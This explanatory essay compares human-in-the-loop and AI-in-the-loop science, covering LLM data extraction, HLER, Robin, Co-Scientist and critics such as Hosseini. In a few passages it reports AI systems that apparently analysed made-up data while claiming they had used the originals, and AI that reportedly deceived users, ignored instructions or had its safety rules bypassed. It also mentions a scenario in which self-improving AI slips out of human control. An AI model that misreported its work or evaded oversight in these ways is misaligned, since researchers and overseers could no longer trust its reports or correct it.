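# Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop research: who holds judgement in science

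## What the two terms mean and who decides in each

"Human-in-the-loop" and "AI-in-the-loop" name two opposite ways of dividing research between people and artificial intelligence. In human-in-the-loop research, an AI system does most of the work, and people verify, correct or approve it. In AI-in-the-loop research, people do the work and make the decisions, and an AI system supports or checks them. Many tasks can be divided in either way, including data extraction, a slow stage of a systematic review.

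A systematic review collects the studies on one question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and works out what they show together. Someone first has to copy details of each clinical trial onto a form: how many patients took part, which treatment they got, what the researchers measured and what they found. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol, lists 70 such items for each of 100 trials. People doing this leave items out, mistype numbers and misread what a trial measured. Cochrane, an organisation whose methods many reviewers treat as the standard, therefore requires two people to extract outcome data separately. Where time or money is short, one person extracts the data and another checks it.

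AI can take either of those two places. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education*, Schroeder, Jaldi and colleagues (2025) put it in the first. Their program, AIDE, sends a paper to a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read, write and reason in ordinary language and code. The model's answers appear in boxes beside the paper. For each answer, the researcher can press a button to scroll to the page it came from, and can correct the answer if it is wrong. An answer enters the form only when the researcher presses a second button. Some users asked for a way to record all the answers at once, but Schroeder and colleagues declined to add it.

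Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, used an LLM to check a human reviewer's work. The reviewer had already extracted data by hand from 119 documents about health goals in spatial planning. The team gave ten of these documents, with the reviewer's finished entries, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, and asked for corrections. They then repeated the exercise after planting mistakes in the entries, such as wrong publication dates, passages in the wrong column and entries swapped between documents.

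*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an intermediate design, in which a person and an AI tool each extract the data and a second person looks only at the places where the two disagree. It calls for a human extraction first because the AI tools tested sometimes made values up.

A person makes the final decision in all of these designs, but the designs differ in what that person has read by then. Someone using AIDE may have seen little more than the page the button opened, whereas a reviewer who extracts data by hand has had to search the whole document.

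### Where the phrase comes from

The word "loop" probably comes from control theory, as *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) suggests. A control system measures its state, compares it with the state it should be in, acts on the difference and measures again. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot to close this loop.

By the 1960s engineers were describing that pilot in equations. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume for NASA subtitled "Man in the Loop", modelled the human operator as one more component. The model included a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, a gain (how strongly the operator responds to an error) and terms for how far the operator runs ahead of the signal or lags behind it. But Smith also observed that a pilot on board has command of the vehicle "by convention", whatever the analysis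 shows. A pilot who may have to take over must watch the loop all the time, so designers may as well give the pilot a part in it. As a result, pilots can end up with tasks that an automatic system would have done efficiently. Smith considered "How much should man participate?" one of the hardest questions in designing any manned system, and one that engineers had not always answered by analysis.

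Machine learning researchers adopted the phrase "human in the loop" and changed the person's role. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1990s formalised active learning, in which a program chooses the examples whose labels would help it most and asks an expert to label them. The expert's labels improve the model, but the expert does not direct the program. The phrase now covers both a pilot in charge of a machine and a labeller who supplies one with data, which partly explains the confusion that followed.

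The vocabulary has kept growing. Methnani and colleagues use "in the loop" for a person who influences every decision cycle, "on the loop" for a supervisor who steps in when needed, and "out of the loop" for cases where the system acts alone. Lazaros and colleagues find no standard terminology in the field and also list "over the loop", "under the loop" and "along the loop".

### The recommender and the physician

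In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) use two examples to argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop should be called AI-in-the-loop.

The first is a system that recommends videos. A person may correct an unsuitable recommendation or deliberately feed the system bad content. In both cases, the AI weighs this input against its own objective and decides what to show.

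In the second example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's painful knee injury, and an AI system suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute and relieving it matters more, or may change it because the patient never mentioned having diabetes. Either way, the physician decides. The physician could still treat the patient without the AI, though perhaps less well, whereas the recommender would not exist without AI.

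Natarajan and colleagues draw three differences between the two kinds of system, and the first is control. A human-in-the-loop system is a largely autonomous agent that sometimes requests help from people, whereas an AI-in-the-loop system intervenes in a decision that people were already making.

The second difference is the source of bias. An AI that learns from people inherits their prejudices along with those in its historical data, and a malicious adviser can steer it, so the designers have to estimate how much to trust each human source. When a person decides with AI support, bias can come from both the model and the way the person interprets its output. A physician, for example, may trust the suggestions that confirm a first impression and dismiss the rest. This is why Natarajan and colleagues ask for transparency and explanation especially in AI-in-the-loop systems.

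Evaluation is the third. One can score the recommender by the share of its outputs that are right. That score is a poor measure of the steroid warning, which could be accurate every time without changing any prescriptions, or could change prescriptions without making patients better off. The test has to include the physician and the patient, by comparing health outcomes with and without the AI component. Natarajan and colleagues want designers to ask first whether a task that people already perform needs AI at all.

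The control test is the most useful part of the paper, but the authors do not apply it consistently. They classify fraud detection as human-in-the-loop and describe it as AI flagging suspicious transactions that people then confirm. If a flag has no effect until somebody confirms it, that person has the final say, and the system is AI-in-the-loop by the control test. The authors also note that the two kinds are usually nested, with well-defined subtasks inside loosely defined ones. This reduces the problem but does not settle who decides in a given case.

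### Producer, checker and decider

Schroeder and colleagues instead distinguish the two terms by who does most of the work, a distinction they credit to a 2019 article by Dellermann and colleagues. They call AIDE human-in-the-loop because its AI makes the first pass through the paper, although the researcher rules on every entry.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *KnowledgeShovel*, distinguish the two terms by whether the scientists serve the model or the model serves the scientists. They studied geoscientists who build databases from thousands of published papers. Human-in-the-loop, in their usage, means that scientists label data to improve a model. This was not worthwhile for the geoscientists, because training a sufficiently precise model took about as much labelled data as they needed to extract, and they still had to proofread the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore added general-purpose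 AI modules to the geoscientists' existing workflow, let the scientists correct the output at each step, and called the result AI-in-the-loop.

The clearest conflict in how the two terms are used comes from local government. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes software for British planning offices that reads an incoming document and fills in its title, date and scale. A planning officer checks each field, corrects it where necessary and saves the record, which is exactly what the AIDE user does. But Malmqvist and Barber call this AI-in-the-loop, because "the system proposes and the planner disposes". They keep the term human-in-the-loop for an AI that acts alone and passes only the exceptional cases to a person.

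The dispute disappears when people ask separately who produces a workflow's output, who checks it, and who has the final say.

| Workflow | Producer | Checker | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video recommender, "human-in-the-loop" for Natarajan and colleagues | AI | Person who gives feedback | AI |
| Steroid prescription, "AI-in-the-loop" for Natarajan and colleagues | Physician | AI | Physician |
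| AIDE, "human-in-the-loop" for Schroeder and colleagues | AI | Researcher | Researcher |
| Planning documents, "AI-in-the-loop" for Malmqvist and Barber | AI | Planning officer | Planning officer |
| KnowledgeShovel, "AI-in-the-loop" for Zhang and colleagues | AI, one step at a time | Geoscientist | Geoscientist |
| Review of finished entries by Stewart-Evans and colleagues | Researcher | AI | Researcher |

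AIDE, the planning software and KnowledgeShovel have the same entries in all three columns, although they are described by opposite labels. In each, AI produces and people verify, so all three are human-in-the-loop in the sense given at the start. The choice of label reflects whether the emphasis is on the labour AI saves or the authority people keep.

A person can therefore make all the decisions without producing any of the content. Someone who accepts every suggestion in AIDE, for example, has decided on each entry without typing any of them. Conversely, the geoscientist who labels training data does a great deal of work but has no say in what the finished model outputs.

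People may do little or none of the checking. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a self-updating meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of research on human-AI collaboration. AI agents screen papers, judge whether they qualify and extract the numbers. Another agent, built on a model from a different company, re-examines a random 30 papers at each step. The researchers also checked samples of 30 themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. For papers outside the samples, AI is in practice both the producer and the decider.

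The decider's column shows who has the authority to decide, but that person may not be able to exercise it effectively. A person who approves a system's actions may lack the information to judge them, as Methnani and colleagues point out, or may control one part of a process whose critical parts lie elsewhere. Even a well-informed person may fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Automation bias is hard to detect from the outside. When Malmqvist and Barber tested their software under controlled conditions, users accepted 92 per cent of its suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. Either good suggestions or users who had stopped looking closely could have produced those figures. Automation bias can also affect a reviewer whose work an AI has checked, if the reviewer takes a lack of corrections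 as proof that the work had no errors.

### Three kinds of judgement

A study calls for at least three kinds of judgement: which question to pursue, whether a result is correct, and what it means. Different parties can hold them, so "Who decides?" is still too coarse a question for research. A team may write its own question and interpret its own findings, but let an AI settle what each trial reported.

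Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) treat the three differently in *ARISMA*, a set of guidelines for AI in systematic reviews. AI may suggest other ways to frame a question or point out that it is too broad, but people must settle the final wording. If the question shifts while the team is rewriting its instructions to the model, nobody can tell which question the model's measured accuracy applies to. They are more permissive about correctness, and allow AI to help judge whether a study qualifies once the team has measured its performance against human decisions. For meaning, they count an interpretation written by an AI as a draft and never as evidence, and they cite research in which LLM summaries of science were nearly five times as likely as human ones to generalise too broadly.

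A typical extraction error shows why it helps to distinguish the three. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for systematic reviews, lists among its known failures that the AI takes numbers from the wrong table and confuses two groups of patients. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone the researchers assigned to a treatment, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment as planned. A paper may report both figures, and the AI can copy the per-protocol figure accurately when the review's question is about everyone assigned to the drug. A checker who only confirms that the number is in the paper will miss the error, because judging whether the figure is correct requires knowing the question. Even when the AI copies both figures correctly, somebody has to judge what a large difference between them means, including whether patients stopped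 taking the drug because of its side effects.

### Precision and recall

Researchers who test a checker or an extractor measure its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, or TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of all real items that get flagged, or TP / (TP + FN). Here TP stands for true positives (correct flags), FP for false positives (false alarms) and FN for false negatives (misses). Suppose a form contains 40 errors and an AI checker flags 20 entries, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 15 out of 40, or 37.5 per cent. Many studies also give the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and which falls sharply when either is low.

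For extraction, the "flagged" items are the data that the extractor pulls out of a paper. A human verifier can see low precision from the wrong entries on the form, but may miss low recall because the data the AI left out are not there to check. When Stewart-Evans and colleagues used the LLM for extraction, its precision was above 90 per cent and its recall below 25 per cent, so a person who inspected only its entries would have found few errors even though most of the material was missing. Malmqvist and Barber put recall first for a related reason. Their software also finds personal details that officers must black out before publication, and a name it misses may go online.

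Both measures assume that somebody knows the right answers, and studies differ in whom they trust to know them. Stewart-Evans and colleagues relied on the reviewer who had made the original extraction. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, a senior researcher who does not know which team used AI will rule on each disagreement between the two teams, but an error that both teams make will count as agreement. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) used LLMs to repeat the data extraction from a review of 536 COVID-19 models. The researchers argue that where two LLMs agree with each other and differ from the human entry, it is reasonable to suspect that the human entry is wrong.

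The rules for counting an extraction as correct also vary. Helms Andersen and colleagues scored an AI extraction with one missing value as correct, reasoning that the human extractor would already have that value and could confirm it with little effort. This is fair when the AI works alongside a person, but the missing value would be an error if the AI worked first and alone, so a recall figure from one setting can't simply be applied to the other.

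## The case for AI that does the research while people verify it

The case for human-in-the-loop research starts from a shortage of human attention. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers report reading about 200 to 300 articles a year, while many fields publish thousands. When Google DeepMind (2026) announced a system called Co-Scientist, it described the search for good hypotheses as "a significant bottleneck for progress". Proponents argue that if AI can read, propose, analyse and draft faster than people can, people should spend their time on the decisions.

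Advocates describe this as a promotion for scientists. Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose AI Scientist writes whole papers, said in a statement quoted in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* that scientists will "move up the food chain". Kohli (2026), writing about research at Google DeepMind, expects people to go from solving puzzles to being "the architects of profound questions". In practice, AI often drafts the questions too, and people choose among them.

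### From a dataset to a draft paper

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) turns a dataset into an economics paper and pauses twice for a person to make a decision (Zhu and Wang, 2026). It uses seven specialised agents, built around the LLM Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each passes its results to the next. In one run, a researcher gave the system the China Health and Nutrition Survey, a field (labour economics) and a group of interest (rural women).

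An auditing agent first listed the survey's 285 variables, which cover 1989 to 2011. A profiling agent summarised the 57,203 observations, found income missing from 23 per cent of them, and warned that the causal links between education and occupation might be hard to separate. After that, another agent wrote eight candidate questions. A screening step scored them and found that the data could answer seven.

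At this first human gate, the researcher picks a question or requests a new batch under different constraints. In this run, the researcher picked the top-ranked question, which was whether more education narrows the occupational gender gap among rural women.

The agents then prepared the data, planned a fixed-effects regression, which compares each person with themselves at other dates, and left the arithmetic to ordinary statistical software. A writing agent produced a draft of 5,563 words. A reviewer agent scored it out of 10, suggested that cause and effect might run the other way, and asked for further analyses. Over three rounds of revision, the score rose from 4.6 to 6.5. At the second gate, a person decides whether the paper is credible and interesting enough to finalise.

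Zhu and Wang ran HLER 14 times on three datasets, and 12 runs produced a complete paper with no human help beyond the two gates. A run typically took 20 to 25 minutes and cost $0.80 to $1.50 in LLM fees. When HLER inspected the data before proposing questions, two researchers judged 69 of 79 candidate questions feasible (87 per cent), against 34 of 82 (41 per cent) when the same LLM knew only the dataset's name and a broad topic. A question counted as feasible if the variables existed, the design suited the data and HLER's methods could handle it, so a feasible question could still be dull.

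The evidence for the papers' quality is much weaker. The reviewer agent's average mark rose from 4.8 to 6.3, but the same LLM wrote and marked the papers, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge, and the mark for novelty barely moved. The gender-gap paper also shows how much a person has to notice at the second gate while reading 7,282 words of fluent prose. A fixed-effects model can estimate the effect of education only from people whose education changed between survey rounds, and few adults' education changes. Relating education to occupation also does not, by itself, measure a gap between women and men.

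### Treatments proposed by AI and tested by people

*Nature* published papers on two more ambitious systems on 19 May 2026. Both propose treatments that people can test on living cells.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and an AI system took turns in a search for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin, built by the non-profit FutureHouse, read the literature and suggested helping certain cells in the retina to engulf and clear material. It assessed candidate drugs, people tested ten in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the data and found one that worked. It then proposed an experiment on gene activity to learn why. People ran it, and Robin's analysis pointed to a gene for a pump that moves fats out of the cells. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs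 for people to test, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors already use against glaucoma.

Rodriques and colleagues say that Robin produced all the hypotheses, choices of experiment, data analyses and main figures, while people did the physical experiments. But people also built the workflow and applied it to this disease. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts also worked through the same raw data and confirmed Robin's conclusions. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of AI scientist systems, lists Robin among the systems that do not write papers.

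People made more of the choices with Google's Co-Scientist. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, and agents built on the LLM Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, check them for flaws against the literature and compare them two at a time in debates. Winning a debate raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess. Another agent combines and revises the top-rated hypotheses to produce new ones. The scientist can add ideas or criticisms along the way and receives a ranked list of hypotheses at the end.

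A clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal for the work on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and reviewing the output took about three hours. Oncologists chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions to test in the laboratory, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist then searched without expert feedback for drugs that nobody had yet tested against the disease. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. One type of leukaemia cell was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the non-leukaemia comparison cells, but two other types were less sensitive than the comparison cells.

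| Step | HLER | Robin | Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the topic | Person | People | People |
| Proposes hypotheses | AI | AI | AI, and people if they wish |
| Chooses which to pursue | Person | AI | People |
| Carries out the study | AI, on existing data | People, in the laboratory | People, in the laboratory |
| Analyses the results | AI | AI, and people as a check | People |
| Approves the paper | Person | People | People |

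Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward because they propose a particular drug for a particular disease. This also makes them easy to test, since an experiment can show whether the drug inhibits the cells, regardless of what the AI argued or the oncologist hoped. There is no such test for HLER's papers, so the person at the second gate has to judge them by reading.

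### Is checking cheaper than producing?

Delegating research to AI saves people time only if they can check a result faster than they could produce it. Suppose a person needs P hours to do a piece of work and c hours to check an AI's attempt, and a share q of the attempts pass. The person then spends an average of c/q hours checking for each accepted result, so delegation saves time when c/q is less than P. If half the attempts pass, checking one must take less than half as long as doing the work.

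The leukaemia study seems to meet this condition easily. Experts spent about four hours on work that, according to the scientists involved, would otherwise have taken days or even weeks. But they spent those hours deciding which ideas were worth testing. Finding out whether the drugs worked required laboratory experiments, and testing a drug takes as much laboratory work whether an AI or an oncologist suggests it. AI saves laboratory time only if its suggestions succeed more often than people's. Three of the five drugs tested succeeded, but showing that this is a better rate would require a comparable set of drugs that oncologists had picked unaided.

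The effort needed for a check also varies with the field and the checker. Software can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can do the same for an economics paper. Even careful reading may not be enough. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team caught two AI systems apparently analysing made-up data while reporting that they had used the original data. He told Undark that journals should audit the logs and code behind AI-generated research. These audits would catch more problems, but they would take more work and so make c larger.

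*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (Seto, 2026) describes a quick check that caught an AI agent's error. Seto had asked the agent to group contaminated sites in the United States by the chemicals found there. The agent grouped the rows of the data file instead, and a site with one chemical in both soil and groundwater has two rows. Seto noticed because the total did not match the 181 sites counted earlier. Comparing two totals is far quicker than redoing the analysis, but Seto had to know how the file was organised to see what had gone wrong. Seto concludes that people who direct such agents need subject expertise and the ability to read code. For anyone without both, c may be no smaller than P.

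### Is a veto enough?

Advocates also assume that people who can refuse a result still hold the judgement. Zhu and Wang believe HLER's two gates keep the critical scientific decisions under the researcher's control. The researcher can refuse anything, but the AI writes the list of questions and makes every choice between the gates, including which observations to exclude and which regression to run. The researcher exercises the three kinds of judgement only by picking a question from the list and then accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, a single decision that covers both correctness and meaning.

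A veto can even do harm if people use it to pick the interesting results. Suppose a researcher has HLER test 20 independent hypotheses, all of them false, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. If the researcher then approves only the paper with the striking result, they have approved a fluke and rejected the correct findings of no effect. Zhu and Wang warn against this. HLER logs all the questions it generates so that others can see what the researcher passed over, but Zhu and Wang say the log does not solve the problem.

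Seto defends human-in-the-loop research with an analogy. In a university research group, a student or postdoctoral researcher runs the analysis, and a senior scientist reviews, criticises and redirects it before it goes further. The senior scientist keeps control of the research even though somebody else writes the code. Seto argues that an AI agent can take the trainee's place, as long as a person reviews its work at every stage instead of once at the end. The analogy is a good defence of Seto's own workflow but a weaker one of HLER's, where people review the work only when the question is chosen and when the paper is finished.

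Seto also says that, unlike a trainee, an AI agent lacks independent judgement, cannot be held accountable and does not accumulate experience, so the human investigator remains responsible for all of the work. Some systems partly make up for the lack of experience. For example, one of Co-Scientist's agents summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. But a supervisor who has worked with a student for three years knows which mistakes that student tends to make, and can check less as the student improves. The supervisor cannot build up the same knowledge of an AI agent if a new model replaces it every few months.

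### The appeal to speed

The moral argument for this approach rests on speed. Patients lose something with each month that a working treatment is delayed, and a rule that people must do all the research themselves could cause such delays. When asked about doubts over whether Robin's idea was original, White, one of Robin's developers, said in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that in the end "it will be helpful for patients at the end of the pipeline".

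Existing drugs are a good place to look for such gains because doctors already know a lot about their safety. Ripasudil, for example, is already used in the eye. Co-Scientist also helped find that vorinostat, a cancer drug approved in the United States, reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

Still, AI can bring treatments forward only by shortening the slow steps. Proposing a drug may not be one of them, so producing hypotheses faster may only leave more of them waiting for trials. Gottweis and colleagues caution that success in cells does not guarantee success in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three drugs that inhibited leukaemia cells in the first round, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it at the start of treatment instead, which may work better, but only another trial can show that.

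### How much research judgement AI has

Seto's claim that AI agents lack independent judgement can be partly tested. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark gives the model the problem, so it measures only the other two abilities.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes the experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, writes the code and runs them. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same coding agent and limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

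The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a ratio of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per attempt. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight or very large. The ratio for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

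This is strong evidence that AI can now decide what experiment to run next, at least where each experiment quickly produces a score. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, which much of science lacks. They also barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments. TasteVal therefore doesn't test whether an expert working with AI does better than AI alone, which a laboratory would want to know when deciding how to divide its work.

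Models look weaker at choosing problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Training may narrow the gap. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that models tuned on journals' past decisions could judge research pitches, while untuned frontier models barely beat chance. But the tuned models learned what journals accept, which may differ from what is worth studying.

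In an internal experiment at Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

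The 26 per cent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures how much of the work Claude led, and is little help in judging whether the work was worth doing or how much the supervisors had to correct. Research also does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the share of work Claude leads. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

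### Human checking as a passing stage

Some researchers want to make the human checker optional. This idea predates LLMs. *The more you automate, the less you see* describes how King and colleagues built a "Robot Scientist" that identified the functions of yeast genes by itself. Wehr and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Explore Science, have built a system that runs experiments on people. Researchers can intervene at any stage or let it go from hypothesis to manuscript alone. Given three lines of inquiry about memory and mental imagery, it designed the studies, collected data online from 288 participants and wrote three papers. A study took an average of 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, plus roughly $4,500 in payments to the participants.

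Wehr and colleagues argue that autonomous systems could explore areas of science that human limits would leave untouched. If so, requiring a person to understand and approve each step would bring those limits back. They also concede that their system fell short in conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation, which is a reason to have a person decide what its results mean for now.

The developers of Robin and Co-Scientist are more ambiguous. Both say a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But FutureHouse's stated mission is to automate scientific discovery, and Gottweis and colleagues look forward to connecting Co-Scientist to automated laboratories, so that one autonomous system could propose hypotheses, test them and learn from the results.

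If HLER takes 25 minutes to write a paper and a careful economist takes two hours to judge it, the economist accounts for more than four-fifths of the total time. A faster model would increase that share. Anyone who accepted human checking because it was quick will then be tempted to check less, or to hand the checking to another AI.

The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for where this could lead in AI research, AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. The company is unsure whether anyone could keep such systems aligned with human intentions, and warns that rare faults could grow "more frequent but less understood" until people lose control.

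## The case for people who do the research while AI checks it

In June 2026 Mohammad Hosseini, an assistant professor at Northwestern University's medical school, argued in Newsday that science does not need autonomous AI research tools. In Hosseini's view, people should keep doing the research, and developers should build AI that verifies and strengthens it instead of autonomous AI whose output people have to verify.

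The argument starts from the premise that people conceive, carry out and evaluate science, and that it serves human interests. For this reason, some experts doubt whether a machine that generates and tests hypotheses by itself is doing science. Hosseini then reviews the benefits that advocates promise.

In reply to the argument that AI in research will bring better health, Hosseini says that science improves health only when it follows human values, which people disagree about and cannot easily turn into instructions for a machine. The tools are also opaque, and a scientist who cannot see how a system reached a result will struggle to evaluate it. That scientist can tell the public the outcome but not the uncertainties and open questions behind it, and Hosseini thinks public trust depends on communicating those.

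Another claimed benefit is lower cost. Hosseini argues that many such claims leave out the expense of developing and maintaining the systems, their environmental effects, human oversight and work redone after errors. For example, the LLM fee for a run of HLER, the system that writes economics papers, doesn't include the researcher's time.

Hosseini also doubts that autonomous AI will do much about urgent problems such as climate change, because scientists already know enough to act but the world lacks the policies. Built-in safety rules can't be relied on, since AI systems have reportedly deceived users and ignored instructions, and the Financial Times found that people could get round such rules in under ten minutes with freely available software.

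Hosseini concludes that putting people in the loop of an autonomous system makes them "an add-on rather than the core". Science would then lose its human spirit and carry less weight in settling social conflicts. People would lose control over what counts as science, and AI companies would probably gain the most. Hosseini accepts that research led by people is slower but still prefers it.

The premises vary in strength. If the world lacks climate policy rather than climate knowledge, that counts against human climate research as much as against AI's. The cost argument shows that advocates' figures are incomplete, but not that the full cost would exceed a human team's. It also applies to Hosseini's own proposal. Someone who needs P hours to do a piece of work alone needs P + nt hours if an AI checker raises n queries that each take t hours to settle. The checker can save time only by preventing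 mistakes that would take longer to fix later, so the main case for it has to be that it improves research. Hosseini does say that tools should improve rigour and reproducibility.

### Ethics committees and the human in the loop

Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026) had already made a more detailed case in January. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* discusses three kinds of committee that oversee biomedical research. Institutional review boards protect human participants, biosafety committees oversee work with engineered genetic material, and animal care committees judge whether experiments on animals are justified and humane.

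A mistake in this work can kill someone. When Ellen Roche died in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, federal investigators partly blamed an inadequate review of the literature on the drug's risks. Applications to these committees are confidential, so outside readers can't catch errors as they can in a published paper, and an error that the committee misses may stay hidden until it harms someone.

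The application should also show that the researchers have thought about the risks themselves, but an AI could write a flawless application for a team that has not. Hosseini and colleagues therefore think the usual rule for journal articles is too weak for these committees. That rule lets authors use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the text.

Under the heading "Human in the loop is not enough", they argue that the presence of people guarantees neither quality nor safety. They cite the retractions of a paper with an AI-generated picture of a rat with unusual genitals and of 129 papers in the journal *Neurosurgical Review*. Authors, editors, reviewers and copyeditors all worked on such papers and, they write, all failed to prevent publication.

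The details fit this account less well. The publisher of the rat paper disclosed in its *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024) that one reviewer had objected to the figures and asked for changes. The authors did not respond and the journal published the paper anyway, so a human checker caught the problem but could not stop publication. The 129 papers were commentaries and letters, according to Retraction Watch's *As Springer Nature journal clears AI papers, one university’s retractions rise drastically* (2025). The journal withdrew them because they showed strong signs of undisclosed LLM text, and it alleged no factual errors in the retraction notices. Retractions also cover only the bad papers that were published, so they cannot show what share the checkers stopped.

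*Computers can help us to do science, but they can't understand it* (Stevance, 2026) gives a better example: NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted papers containing more than 100 invented citations. The conference's board responded that even if 1.1 per cent of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, their content was not necessarily invalid. That may be so, but a reference to a paper that does not exist is an error, and both the authors and the reviewers let it through. Reviewers tend to skip the dull work of looking up every reference, and a program can do it, so the episode also supports Hosseini's view that AI should do the checking.

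Hosseini and colleagues suggest that review committees use AI after the human reviewers have finished, to look for ethical issues the reviewers overlooked and test whether their decisions are consistent. The institution would have to validate the tool and run it on its own computers, and an AI could not vote or count towards a quorum. Hosseini and colleagues worry that even an AI that only sorts applications beforehand may influence the reviewers and discourage them from reading closely.

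Reviewers who work before seeing the AI's list can help catch more problems. Suppose they overlook 20 per cent of the problems in an application and the AI overlooks 30 per cent. If they work separately and their oversights are unrelated, both will miss 6 per cent of the problems (0.2 × 0.3). If the reviewers start from the AI's list and look no further, they will miss the same 30 per cent as the AI. In practice some problems are hard for everyone, so the figure for separate review would probably be between 6 and 20 per cent.

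An AI check after a full human review saves the committee no time, and it would add to review boards' annual budgets, which Hosseini and colleagues put at between about $295,000 and $2.5 million. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have tested the opposite order, using AI to screen animal research proposals for common errors before human experts review them all. This may spare the experts some routine corrections, but it gives up part of the independence that makes a second check worth having.

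### Augmentation without abdication

Other defenders of human-led science would let AI do much more of the work. In *AI and authorship*, Branas and Levine (2026) defend a principle of "augmentation without abdication", under which scientists should use AI to extend what they can do without giving up their autonomy, independence or responsibility. They argue that people must choose the questions, make the decisions along the way, interpret the results and draw the conclusions, rather than just give final approval to a process that machines largely directed.

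Their main argument is that science as a whole corrects itself because many people try different approaches independently and evidence then selects among them. If most laboratories rely on similar models trained on similar data, their results will become more alike. Laboratories that share a model will also miss the same things, just as a reviewer who relies on the AI's list misses whatever it leaves out.

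But this is as true of an AI that checks research as of one that produces it. If every journal used the same checker, they would all miss the same errors, and the same unorthodox papers might face problems at every journal.

Branas and Levine list what AI may and may not do, and their lists show how hard it is to separate the two. AI may generate hypotheses but not initial ideas, and may validate data but not assess their quality. Their bans on assessing quality and bias would rule out some of the checking that Hosseini wants from AI. Yet they allow AI to help develop protocols, write code and analyse data, so it could produce much of the research. They reserve judgement about the question and the meaning for people. HLER would fail their test because the AI writes the questions that the researcher picks from, but Co-Scientist might pass because a scientist sets the research goal and people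 judge the results.

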